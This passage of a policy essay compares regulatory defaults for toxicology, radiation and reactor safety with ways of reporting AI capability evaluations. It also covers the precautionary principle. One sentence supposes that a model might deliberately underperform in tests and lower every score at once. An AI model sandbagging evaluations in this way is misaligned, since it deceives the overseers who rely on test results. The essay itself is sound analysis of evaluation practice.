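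If risk rises in proportion to dose, 100 mSv would raise a person's chance of dying of cancer from 20% to just under 20.6%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need to follow about 80,000 people who had received the dose and 80,000 similar people who had not, all until death. For 10 mSv they would need about 8 million in each group, because detecting an effect one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many people.

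Critics of the straight-line model point to the lack of evidence for harm at low doses. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) reports that a team at Idaho National Laboratory concluded in 2025 that studies have generally not shown statistically significant harm from doses below 100 mSv when people receive them slowly. The Health Physics Society, a professional body for radiation safety, takes a similar view. But studies of ordinary size would usually fail to find an effect at these doses even if the straight line were exactly right, so their failure to find one is weak evidence for a threshold.

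The largest studies tend to support the straight line. Haylock and colleagues still found a significant trend when they left out doses above 100 mSv. In 2023, Richardson and colleagues pooled the records of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States and found a steeper slope at low doses than over the whole range, which would mean that the straight line understates the risk at low doses. Neither result settles what happens at 1 or 5 mSv. Cells can repair some damage to their DNA, and *Updated Mortality Analysis of SELTINE, the French Cohort of Nuclear Workers, 1968–2014* still treats the shape of the curve below about 100 mSv as an open question.

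In May 2025 President Trump declared in an executive order that the linear model lacked a sound scientific basis. He told the NRC to reconsider the model and the rule that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and to consider fixed limits instead. If every dose carries some risk, as the model assumes, it seems to follow that companies should keep reducing doses even below the legal limit. ALARA has required them to do so, within reason, for about 50 years.

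In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the linear model and drop ALARA. It found no alternative model with enough scientific support to use in regulation. It also rejected the idea of a threshold below which radiation is harmless, citing a 2020 analysis that put any such threshold for cancer at no more than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The general limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public (NRC, 2026), although companies could apply for exceptions. The Idaho team had recommended the same limit for workers but 5 mSv for the public.

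The Nuclear Regulatory Commission complained that companies and inspectors had come to read ALARA, the rule that radiation doses be kept "as low as reasonably achievable", as requiring doses as low as possible. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reported that the commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared the rule to telling drivers who already have a speed limit that they must also go as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replied that without ALARA companies would lose the incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

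Under the proposal, a company could decline to add protection for workers below the limit by showing that it costs too much. *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* (Zhang, 2026) gives $5,200 per person-rem as the NRC's example of a reasonable price. One person-rem is 10 mSv to one person, or 1 mSv to each of ten people. If risk rises in a straight line with dose, at the rate estimated for the British workers, that comes to about $9 million per cancer death prevented, close to the value US agencies commonly put on a life. So the NRC would keep using the cautious line to estimate risk, but would limit how much a company must spend because of it. The NRC expects the whole package to save the industry about $9.5 million a year, which is very little for an industry of that size.

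Trump's order required final rules by 23 November 2026, according to the NRC, but the agency missed that deadline for its radiation rule. As of September, it planned to publish the final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). In early December 2026, the change was still a proposal and ALARA remained in force.

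### How evidence displaced the default for chloroform

Regulators do sometimes abandon the straight line for a particular substance. When water companies disinfect tap water with chlorine, small amounts of chloroform form in it. High doses of chloroform cause tumours in rats and mice, so EPA applied its default and set the health goal for drinking water at zero. (The goal is an aim. A separate, enforceable limit allowed water companies a small amount.)

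Later research suggested that chloroform causes tumours through a mechanism with a threshold. Chloroform does little direct damage to DNA. The body turns it into a poison that kills liver and kidney cells, and repeated regrowth of the tissue raises the chance of a tumour. A dose too small to kill cells shouldn't start this process. In a pair of experiments that fitted this explanation well, mice given chloroform in corn oil, in one large dose a day, developed liver tumours, but mice of the same strain that drank a similar daily amount in their water did not.

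In March 1998 EPA suggested raising the goal from zero to 300 micrograms per litre, but that December it kept the goal at zero, saying it needed more time to review the science. The chlorine industry sued. In 2000 a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal because the Safe Drinking Water Act required EPA to use the best science available when it made its decision, and EPA had accepted that this science pointed to a threshold.

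EPA then treated chloroform like the preservative above. It took a benchmark dose of 1.2 mg/kg a day from a study that gave dogs chloroform for more than seven years, and divided it by 100 to get about 0.01 mg/kg a day. For a 70 kg adult who drinks two litres of water a day, that is 0.7 mg a day, or 0.35 mg per litre. EPA reserved four-fifths of this allowance for chloroform from other sources, such as the air in a shower, and in 2006 set the goal at 0.07 mg (70 micrograms) per litre. The evidence had led EPA to drop the linear default for chloroform, but EPA kept the two factors of ten because nobody had shown that people react to chloroform as dogs do or that all people react alike.

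Much of the chloroform research came from the Chemical Industry Institute of Toxicology, which chemical companies funded and McClellan once led. A cautious default gives companies a reason to pay for such studies. The evidence for relaxing a limit therefore often comes from people who want it relaxed, so someone independent has to check it.

A regulator needs to say in advance what evidence would justify departing from a default. Barnard and colleagues recount that a National Academy of Sciences committee told EPA in 1994 to adopt principles for choosing its defaults and for departing from them, but could not agree on what the principles should be. Barnard and colleagues wanted EPA to use defaults only where it had no relevant data. EPA moved some way towards this position in 2005, when it told assessors to examine all the evidence first and use a default only if they still needed one. It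 kept the straight line as the default for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, and for those whose mechanism nobody understands. A company that wants another curve for its chemical therefore has to explain how the chemical causes tumours, which is much harder than pointing out that the line is uncertain.

### The benzene decision

A default like the straight line can also lead a regulator to act without estimating how large the risk is. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had good evidence that benzene, a solvent, causes leukaemia at much higher exposures, but it had not estimated how many workers would fall ill at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to assume that no level of a carcinogen is safe and to set the limit as low as industry could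 manage.

The Supreme Court struck down the new limit in 1980, by five votes to four and without a majority opinion. Justice Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that OSHA first had to find that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that a lower limit would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol fumes significant.

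Stevens allowed OSHA to use conservative assumptions about carcinogens, "risking error on the side of overprotection rather than underprotection", as long as a body of reputable scientific thought supported them. He did not require certainty or best estimates. OSHA could draw a straight line to estimate the risk at 10 parts per million, but it could not skip the estimate and regulate simply because such a line implies some risk at any exposure above zero.

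Justice Marshall objected in dissent that science sometimes cannot supply such an estimate, and that workers would then bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Events over the next seven years gave some support to both him and Stevens. OSHA did manage to estimate that 45 years of work at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 per 1,000 at 1 part per million. The risk at 10 parts per million was far above Stevens's one in a thousand, and in 1987 OSHA set the same limit that the Court had struck down. Nicholson and Landrigan calculated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths.

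### What carries over to AI

The benchmark dose has a direct counterpart in capability evaluations. If a model fails at a dangerous task in all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 1,000 failed attempts, that upper limit is 0.3%. A developer that reports only "no successes" gets the same credit for ten attempts as for 1,000, just as the company with ten rats did. If it had to report the upper limit instead, fewer attempts would make the model look more dangerous, so the developer would have a reason to test more.

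Regulators could also borrow the factor for missing data. If a developer has not run a certain kind of test, the default could be to assume a bad result until it does, with a published account of what would count as a good enough test. The benzene decision suggests a limit on such defaults: whoever imposes them should still estimate how much harm the assumed ability could do. (The decision interpreted a law on workplace safety, so it does not bind anyone who regulates AI.)

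Toxicology's numerical safety factors, such as dividing a dose by ten, don't carry over to AI test scores. A tenth of a test score has no fixed meaning, whereas a tenth of a dose means the same thing for every chemical. If a hypothetical model became dangerous once an attacker could get it to complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks, dividing by ten would set the alarm at six tasks. The easiest six might be exercises that any student can do, and nobody could say why the divisor should be ten rather than two.

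Toxicologists can defend their factors of ten because they have compared animals with people for many substances. AI evaluators need a similar comparison between what a developer's testers get out of a model and what a determined attacker gets out of it later, but few cases have been measured. AI models can also change after testing. The chloroform in tap water is the same chemical the dogs received, whereas users can give a tested model new tools or train it further.

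The two fields also extrapolate in opposite directions. Toxicologists can give rats enough of a chemical to make them ill and then estimate what happens at lower doses. OSHA could likewise start from workers who had died of leukaemia. AI testers know how earlier, weaker models turned out and must guess what a stronger one could do. The straight line runs between zero and a measured harm. AI testers have no catastrophe to measure, so a developer that drew such a line would have to invent its upper end.

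Lehman and Fitzhugh had little data when they proposed their safety factor in 1954, so a lack of data alone doesn't rule out choosing one for AI. Later toxicologists could check the factor against what happened in people and change the parts that failed. AI developers could begin by publishing each model's pre-release score alongside the best score anyone later got from it on the same tasks. After a few dozen models, the ratios between the two scores would give a regulator some basis for choosing one factor over another.

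## Whether caution belongs in the estimate or in the decision

Toxicologists add most of their caution when they estimate a hazard, for instance by dividing a dose by an uncertainty factor. Someone who uses the *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule starts with their best estimate of the probability and adds caution in the decision, by acting even when that probability is low. An organisation that adds caution at both stages can end up far more cautious than anyone intended.

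The National Research Council committee that advised EPA on its defaults split over which method was better, and its report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), prints the two positions as appendices N-1 and N-2. The whole committee agreed that assessors should quantify their uncertainty. It held that the decision-maker should choose how cautious to be, but must know the uncertainty to make an informed choice.

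### The two appendices

In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel (1994) wanted EPA to list the models that knowledgeable scientists find plausible and adopt the one that tends to give the highest risk estimates. EPA would replace that model only when scientists generally agreed that another had become the most protective plausible one.

An industry group compared EPA's risk estimates to an inflated guess at how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Appendix N-1 replies that most travellers want an inflated guess, because arriving ten minutes late for a flight is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. For example, a traveller may not know whether the airline will have one ticket agent and a 20-minute queue, or a dozen agents and no queue. If she allows for the average wait of ten minutes, she misses the flight in the first case and wastes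 ten minutes in the second.

If each minute late is 19 times as bad as each minute early, a traveller should allow enough time to have a 95% chance of arriving on time, since 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. Finkel pointed out in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989) that anyone who describes a risk by its 95th percentile makes the same judgement, treating underestimating the risk as 19 times as bad as overestimating it by the same amount.

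Finkel argued that best estimates contain value judgements too. The most likely value gives the best chance of being exactly right, however large the error when it is wrong. The median makes overestimates and underestimates equally common but ignores their size. The mean accounts for size but treats an overestimate as just as bad as an equally large underestimate. The three can differ by orders of magnitude, so a scientist who picks one is also judging which errors matter.

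He also doubted that decision-makers could add the caution afterwards. They don't know what they are guarding against unless they have seen the more worrying models. Adding a standard margin to every best estimate would protect people too much in some cases and too little in others.

McClellan and North replied in *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* (Appendix N-2). They thought that if an assessment gives one number based on conservative assumptions, whoever picks the assumptions decides the policy, and that scientists are no better qualified than other citizens to make that choice. They accepted EPA's conservative defaults where data were missing, but they didn't want conservatism to be the test for replacing a default, because a well-supported model could then be rejected in favor of a cruder one that gave a higher number.

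McClellan and North used formaldehyde as their example. EPA's default put the upper limit on the cancer risk from breathing air with 1 part per million of formaldehyde at 16 in 1,000. Measurements of how much formaldehyde reached the tissues of rats lowered the limit to 2.8 in 1,000, and similar measurements in monkeys lowered it to 0.33 in 1,000, a nearly 50-fold drop from the default. Finkel's test would allow the same change once scientists generally agreed that the old figure was no longer plausible. But when both models remain plausible, Finkel would keep the higher estimate, while McClellan and North would show the decision-maker both estimates.

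They also used the airport example. They would tell the traveller that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that traffic adds 10 to 30 minutes and a less than 5% chance that the drive takes more than an hour. Someone catching the last flight of the day could then allow an hour, while someone whose flight runs every hour could allow less.

Finkel answered that he had never wanted assessors to report a single number. But his range would cover only the uncertainty within the chosen model, and would leave out the probability that a milder model is correct. This omission is serious when the main doubt is whether there is any hazard, as it often is with an AI model near a capability threshold. A decision-maker needs that probability to apply the *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule, and McClellan and North's way of reporting includes it.

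### How cautious assumptions multiply

Nichols and Zeckhauser argued in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986) that assumptions that each look reasonable can together produce an unreasonable result. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor sets each at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times too high. They cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried only two values for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate, which EPA's usual procedure would have used, was 35,000 times the lowest.

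Assessors often aim for a percentile rather than a multiple. Suppose a risk is the product of three independent factors: the concentration of a chemical, how much of it people take in, and the harm per unit. An assessor sets each factor at its 95th percentile, so each has a 5% chance of being too low. Suppose also that the factors are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve, and that the three logarithms have the same standard deviation, *σ*.

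1. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645*σ* above its median.
2. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the assessor's product is 3 × 1.645*σ*, or 4.93*σ*, above the median product.
3. Independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the product is only √3 × *σ*, or 1.73*σ*.
4. The assessor's figure is therefore 4.93/1.73, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median, which is close to the 99.8th percentile.

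The assessor meant to accept a 5% chance of underestimating the risk but has accepted about 0.2%. Finkel distinguished prudence, which is a choice, from this kind of misestimation, in which an estimate is more cautious than the assessor intends or the decision-maker realises. He also opposed misestimation.

Some critics exaggerated the effect by multiplying the 5% chances together, concluding that an estimate built from five such factors had only a 1 in 3 million chance of being too low. As Finkel pointed out, that covers only the cases in which all five factors are too low, but one large underestimate can outweigh four overestimates. The correct figure for five equally uncertain lognormal factors is about 1 in 8,500.

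The calculation also assumes that the errors have separate causes. If one cause made all three factors too low, the errors would not cancel and the product would stay at the 95th percentile. AI testers should expect some shared error, since a model that deliberately underperformed in tests could lower every score at once.

### Finkel's reply about the mean

A percentile shows how often an estimate will be too low, but not by how much. Many risks can't fall below zero but can be very large, and the few very large values pull the mean far above the median. Appendix N-1 gives the example of a risk that is uncertain by a factor of 10 at one standard deviation, which means there is about a two-thirds chance that the true value lies between a tenth of the median and ten times the median.

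For a lognormal quantity, the mean is the median multiplied by *e* to the power *σ*²/2. Here *σ* is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.30, so the mean is about 14 times the median. The 90th percentile is about 19 times the median, a little above the mean. An estimate at the 90th percentile may therefore sound cautious but be close to neutral, and the median would understate the expected harm by a factor of about 14.

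How far this answers the complaint about compounding depends on how uncertain each factor is:

| Each factor is uncertain by a factor of | Mean, as a multiple of the median | 95th percentile, as a multiple of the median | Product of three 95th percentiles, as a multiple of the mean product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 14 | 58 |
| 10 | 14 | 44 | 30 |
| 27 | about 230 | about 230 | about 1 |

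With tenfold uncertainty in each factor, the product of the three 95th percentiles is about 86,000 times the median but only 30 times the mean. Finkel's reply removes most of the apparent exaggeration, but a thirtyfold overestimate is still large. The overestimate relative to the mean is greatest at around fivefold uncertainty and disappears only at about 27-fold or more, when each factor's 95th percentile is no higher than its mean.

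The reply also doesn't affect Nichols and Zeckhauser's own calculation. They started with factors set at twice their *expected* values, and an expected value already accounts for rare large values.

Correcting the compounding can make the estimate too low. An assessor who noticed that the estimate was at the 99.8th percentile might instead use the 95th percentile of the whole product. With three factors, each uncertain tenfold, that figure would be a quarter of the mean. Other assumptions in an assessment may also understate the risk. For vinyl chloride, which causes liver cancer, a straight line fitted to high-dose data gave a potency nine times lower than one fitted to low-dose data. Removing only the cautious assumptions from such an assessment could leave its estimate too low.

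Finkel's argument depends on a long tail of very large values, and usually nobody has measured that tail. Deaths or financial losses from an AI model might well have one, but a test score can't. If the median estimate of an attacker's success rate is 20%, the mean can't be 14 times higher, because a rate can't exceed 100%.

The argument about medians and means continued for decades. In 2009 a National Research Council panel recommended that EPA raise its cancer risk estimates about sevenfold to correct for a gap between the two. Bogen (2014) replied that there was no such gap, because EPA's estimates were upper bounds on the average person's risk, not the median person's. This sevenfold disagreement was partly about what EPA's published figures represented. Bogen wanted EPA to use protective upper bounds and best predictions as separate tools.

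### Counting caution twice

In the earlier case, a false alarm costs $200 million and a missed hazard costs $10 billion, so the *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule sets the threshold for acting at about 2%. This low threshold already accounts for a missed hazard being 50 times as costly as a false alarm.

The testers think there is a 0.5% chance that the model is dangerous, but they report 2.5% to be cautious. This exceeds the developer's 2% threshold, so the developer strengthens the safeguards. At the testers' actual estimate of 0.5%, the stronger safeguards would prevent an expected $50 million of harm, while the expected cost of a false alarm is $199 million.

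The testers multiplied the probability by five, which in effect lowered the threshold to 0.4%. That threshold would be right if a missed hazard were about 250 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer's leaders thought they had settled on a ratio of 50, and nobody told them that the testers had changed it.

Nichols and Zeckhauser made the same point about cancer. They argued that if cancer is an especially bad way to die, regulators should give more weight to each cancer death and leave the estimated probability unchanged. They were replying to people who thought this was a reason to exaggerate cancer risks.

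They also showed how an inflated probability can lead someone to the more dangerous choice. One chemical gives a person a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer each year. Another is probably harmless, but there is a 5% chance that its annual risk is 1 in 1,000. Someone who considers only the upper bound for the second chemical would avoid it and accept the first. But the second chemical's expected risk is 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is half the risk of the first.

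The decision rule should therefore use the mean. If scientists are 90% sure that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and think there is a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the mean is 1.9 in 100,000. That is about a fifth of the conservative estimate but nearly twice the most likely one, so it already allows for the possibility that the conservative estimate is right. Finkel is still right that nobody can calculate this mean without first working out how bad the worrying case would be.

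### Exaggeration and priorities

Conservative estimates can also lead a regulator to rank hazards in the wrong order, because in practice they exaggerate some risks more than others. If they exaggerated every risk by the same factor, the ranking would not change. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B then appears two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator with a limited budget tackles the less dangerous substance first.

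When EPA sharply cut the lead allowed in petrol in 1985, critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which raised the question of how the two risks compared. EPA had estimated the benzene risk by drawing a straight line from workers' exposures down to levels more than 1,000 times lower, and had applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only harm that studies had found near current levels. It left women out of its estimate of heart disease because the relevant study had found a significant effect only in men.

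EPA still reached the right decision. Even the inflated estimate for benzene from petrol stations was fewer than four cancers a year, while the lead rule might prevent 5,000 deaths a year. If the gap had been smaller, the difference in methods could have reversed the result.

Finkel accepted that one of the best arguments against conservatism is that a uniform rule produces uneven caution. If assessors always assume that somebody lives at the boundary of a waste site, they will be nearly right about some sites and far too pessimistic about others. In 1994 he suggested that EPA also calculate central estimates to rank risks, though he warned that no single ranking is correct when the risks are very uncertain.

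AI developers could make the same mistake. If a company always reported the highest score any team of testers obtained, a model tested by ten teams would tend to look more dangerous than an identical one tested by two. If the company exaggerated biological risks more than hacking risks, it could spend its safety budget on the smaller problem.

### How the reactor rule changed

Nuclear engineers have used both methods on the same problem. If a large pipe breaks in a water-cooled reactor, the cooling water escapes, and emergency systems have to keep the fuel from overheating. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, set rules for how companies had to calculate whether those systems would be adequate. Appendix K of the rules required them to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power and that the fuel would give off 20% more heat after shutdown than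 the standard figures. The calculated temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel could not exceed 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).

By 1988, years of research had shown that the tubes would stay much cooler in such accidents than the prescribed method predicted. The NRC explained in the Federal Register (1988) that the method had restricted how some reactors ran, which made their electricity more expensive. It could also harm safety, because engineers who rely on an inaccurate picture of an accident may design worse cooling systems and operator procedures. The NRC's staff concluded that better knowledge had made the prescribed method unnecessary.

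The new rule let companies use a realistic model if they checked it against experiments and estimated its uncertainty. The current text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR) still requires them to show a "high level of probability" that the reactor would stay within the limits, and NRC guidance accepts 95%. The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted at the time that the limits had not changed.

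Commissioner Asselstine asked whether the rule should add a fixed amount of conservatism on top of the allowance for uncertainty. The NRC declined because the aim was a realistic calculation and most commenters thought the allowance was cautious enough. Asselstine also pointed out that reactors could now run at higher power and would contain 5% to 10% more radioactive material that a meltdown could release. The staff calculated that a 5% increase in power would make a negligible difference to the risk, and the NRC went ahead with the rule.

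The rule guards against companies correcting only the errors that made their reactors look worse than they were. A company must report promptly when the sizes of the errors in its model add up to more than 50°F, regardless of their direction. If one error raises the calculated temperature by 30°F and another lowers it by 30°F, the result doesn't change, but the company still has to report them because they cast doubt on the model.

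Companies could also keep using Appendix K. Large pipe breaks are so rare that the choice of method hardly affects the risk to the public, and a plant with plenty of spare cooling had little to gain from an expensive new analysis. Eleven years later, most evaluations still used the old method, according to the NRC (1999). In 2000 the NRC relaxed one part of it, allowing companies with more accurate instruments to assume less than 102% of licensed power. This requirement was easy to change because the extra 2% was a separate item whose stated purpose was to cover errors in measuring power.

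The NRC had an unusual amount of research to draw on when it allowed realistic estimates. AI developers have much less evidence about how their tests relate to real attacks, so they have a weaker case for dropping pessimistic assumptions, but they can still show where they make them.

### What a report on an AI model should state

In the earlier hacking example, a model becomes dangerous at 60 tasks out of 100, and five testers guess that a capable attacker would get it to complete 42, 42, 43, 45 and 63. A report that gives only a "conservative estimate" of 55 makes the model look safe. A better report would keep three things apart:

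| | In this example | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | A mean of 47 tasks | The testers |
| Uncertainty | Guesses range from 42 to 63, and one tester in five expects the model to reach 60 | The testers |
| Added caution | Strengthen the safeguards if the chance of reaching 60 is above 2% | The developer's leaders or a regulator |

The chance of danger is one in five, ten times the 2% threshold at which the developer should act, but the single conservative figure did not show this. A reader who thinks 2% is too strict or too lax can use a different threshold without redoing the tests.

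Testers usually have to make some pessimistic assumptions, for instance that attackers have tools as good as their own. They should list these beside the central estimate so that nobody adds a second margin of caution for the same reasons.

McClellan and North were writing about an agency whose decision-makers are public officials. Their division of labour has a weakness in an AI company, where the people who add the caution may be executives under pressure to release the model. If the testers stop adding caution, the final decision may include none. The developer can reduce this danger by publishing its threshold for action before it sees the results.

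### When a conservative default is good enough

Separate estimates take time and money, and many cases don't need them. EPA had to deal with at least 189 hazardous air pollutants and could not analyse each in detail. Both appendices accepted simple, cautious calculations for a first screening. EPA can stop there if a chemical looks harmless even on pessimistic assumptions, but otherwise should look more closely before deciding what to do. A later National Academies report endorsed defaults where a fuller analysis of the uncertainty is unlikely to affect the decision.

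An AI developer could screen models by counting each task a model nearly completes as a success. A small model that completes three of the 100 hacking tasks and comes close on ten more would score 13, which is so far below 60 that nobody needs to survey the testers. A model that completes 40 and comes close on 30 more would score 70. It might still be harmless, but the developer would have a reason to pay for the fuller assessment.

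A default is also useful when nobody can give a credible probability. Nichols and Zeckhauser admitted that regulators could not yet apply their expected-value approach throughout, because experts' guesses were the only evidence for some steps. A developer that has to decide within days may be in the same position.

When a model fails the screening, the testers should set the pessimistic score aside and make a new estimate. In this example, the score of 70 was a reason to investigate. If the testers also used it as their estimate of what attackers could achieve, the developer would count its caution twice.

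## The precautionary principle and the burden of proof

The *F*/(*F* + *M*) rule requires an estimate of how likely the danger is. Supporters of the precautionary principle want a rule that works even when nobody has a credible estimate. In its simplest form, the principle is that people should guard against a serious threat before scientists have proved that it is real. Governments have been writing it into environmental agreements since the 1980s, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also refers to it.

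Supporters of the precautionary principle often combine it with a reversed burden of proof. The company must then show that its product is acceptably safe, rather than the regulator having to show that it is dangerous. A regulator can adopt either idea without the other.

### Three versions of the principle

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, most versions share three parts: a harm, uncertainty about it, and an action to prevent it. We can compare versions by how bad the harm must be, how much evidence they require, and what response they call for.

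Governments adopted the best-known version of the precautionary principle at a United Nations conference in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger one at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explains how the Commission intends to apply it.

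| | Rio Declaration | Wingspread statement | Commission's Communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any harm to human health or the environment | Dangerous effects on health or the environment that may breach the level of protection the EU has chosen |
| **Evidence** | Less than full scientific certainty | Cause and effect not fully established | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation, but too little data to determine the risk |
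| **Response** | Do not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Take precautionary measures; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof | Choose a proportionate measure after examining costs and benefits, and review it as the science develops |

Under the Rio version, a government cannot use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, but it can still postpone a measure because it costs too much. The Wingspread statement creates a duty to act, sets no minimum level of harm and does not mention cost. Read literally, it would cover a new kind of kitchen knife. The intended meaning was probably narrower, since *The Precautionary Principle* (1998), by the Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the Wingspread meeting, refers to acting on "substantial scientific evidence of any kind".

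The Commission applies the precautionary principle when deciding how to respond to a risk, not when estimating it. It warns decision-makers not to confuse the principle with the caution scientists apply to their data, such as uncertainty factors. It also accepts that worst-case assumptions exaggerate the risk when they accumulate.

Several of the Commission's demands limit what an official can do in the name of precaution. The official must start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, and must not aim for zero risk. A total ban is sometimes the only response, but the official should first consider milder measures that would protect people equally well. The official must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting. The Commission gives public health more weight than economic considerations, but doesn't say how much more.

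A precautionary measure stays in force until the evidence improves, however long that takes, and the authorities must keep the research going. The Commission adds that authorities shouldn't use tight budgets or political priorities to excuse long delays. Without this condition, a temporary measure could become permanent because nobody studied the risk.

In the earlier invented case, a developer had to choose between light and full safeguards for a model with a 2.8% chance of being dangerous. Under the Rio version, the developer could not use lack of proof of danger as a reason to refuse cost-effective safeguards. Under the Wingspread statement, it would have to take some precaution, but the statement gives no way to choose between the two sets. The Commission requires proportionality, so the developer would have to return to comparing costs and benefits, which favoured the lighter set.

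### The objection that precaution forbids everything

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid every option, including precaution. If the principle requires us to avoid any action that might cause serious harm, it often rules out regulation too, because regulation has its own risks. In Sunstein's view, people overlook this because they tend to concentrate on one danger at a time.

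Nuclear power is a common example. Some critics of precaution claim that fear of accidents stopped American reactor construction after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The country then burned more fossil fuel, and environmentalists now invoke precaution against fossil fuel too. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reply that reactor orders were already falling sharply before the accident, mainly for economic reasons. That weakens the historical claim, but a ban on reactors could still have had the effect the critics describe.

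Critics argue that strong versions of the precautionary principle contradict themselves and that weak ones, like the Rio Declaration's, are trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). The charge of triviality seems too harsh. Regulators often did disregard hazards such as asbestos for lack of proof, so even the weak version forbids a mistake that people make.

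Steel takes the charge of contradiction more seriously and rejects two popular answers to it. Some philosophers would apply the principle only to threats supported by a minimum amount of evidence. That doesn't help when there is equally good evidence that the precaution is harmful. The philosopher Per Sandin suggested considering only the threat at hand. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics before an operation to prevent infection need not worry that the practice also breeds resistant bacteria. Steel objects that nobody deciding on best practice for surgeons could justify ignoring resistance.

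Steel's answer has two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also forbid it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that meets the first requirement.

Hansen and Tickner give the example of nitrites, which meat processors use to prevent botulism, an often fatal form of food poisoning. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. A rule against any practice that might kill people would forbid both using nitrites, because of cancer, and banning them, because of botulism. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture instead told processors to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. Processors eventually cut the nitrite left in meat to a fifth of its former level without losing the protection against botulism. A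 rule requiring this measure would pass Steel's consistency test because the measure did not create a comparable danger.

An AI developer can run into the same contradiction. A rule against any step that could possibly lead to thousands of deaths forbids both releasing a model with strong biological skills and withholding it, since the model might have helped to stop an epidemic. The developer could instead require more evidence and respond more narrowly. If tests show that the model gives novices meaningful help with a known pathogen, the developer would block that kind of help. It can apply this rule consistently unless there is similar evidence that blocking such requests would lead to thousands of deaths. If filtering such requests and withdrawing the model completely both give enough protection, filtering is the more efficient choice.

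Steel's requirements eliminate self-defeating rules, but they don't determine how much protection is enough. He would have decision-makers first choose a safety target, and people who disagree about the target will end up with different rules, each consistent.

### Peterson's charge of incoherence

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more technical objection in 2006. He considered the rule that, if two options could lead to equally bad catastrophes, we should choose the one less likely to do so. He argued that this rule contradicts other principles that most people accept as rational. One of these is that a difference in ordinary benefits can balance a small enough difference in the chance of catastrophe.

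Suppose one set of safeguards leaves a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a second leaves a 1.000001% chance but saves the developer $100 million, which it could spend on hospitals. Peterson's precautionary rule requires the first set, even if the difference in risk were a thousand times smaller. Anyone who thinks $100 million outweighs a small enough increase in risk has to reject the rule. Peterson proved a similar result for weaker rules and concluded that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

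Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, rejects several of Peterson's premises. He objects, for example, that the trade-off principle assumes catastrophes and ordinary benefits are comparable, which many supporters of precaution deny. Decision theorists have since extended Peterson's result to cases where values are not comparable, so this objection may not be enough.

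The proof counts most strongly against rules that give absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe. *F*/(*F* + *M*) does not give it that priority, because it allows a large enough saving to outweigh a small enough risk. The Commission doesn't seem to follow such a rule either, since it rejects zero risk and weighs costs. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* likewise directs its criticism at versions of the principle that, unlike Rio's, are not limited to cost-effective measures.

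Peterson still wanted decision-makers to prefer beliefs that protect health over beliefs that are likely to be true. That would put caution back into the estimate, and a decision-maker who also uses a low threshold might count it twice.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

Other philosophers have tried to turn the principle into an exact rule that needs no probabilities. The usual candidate is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

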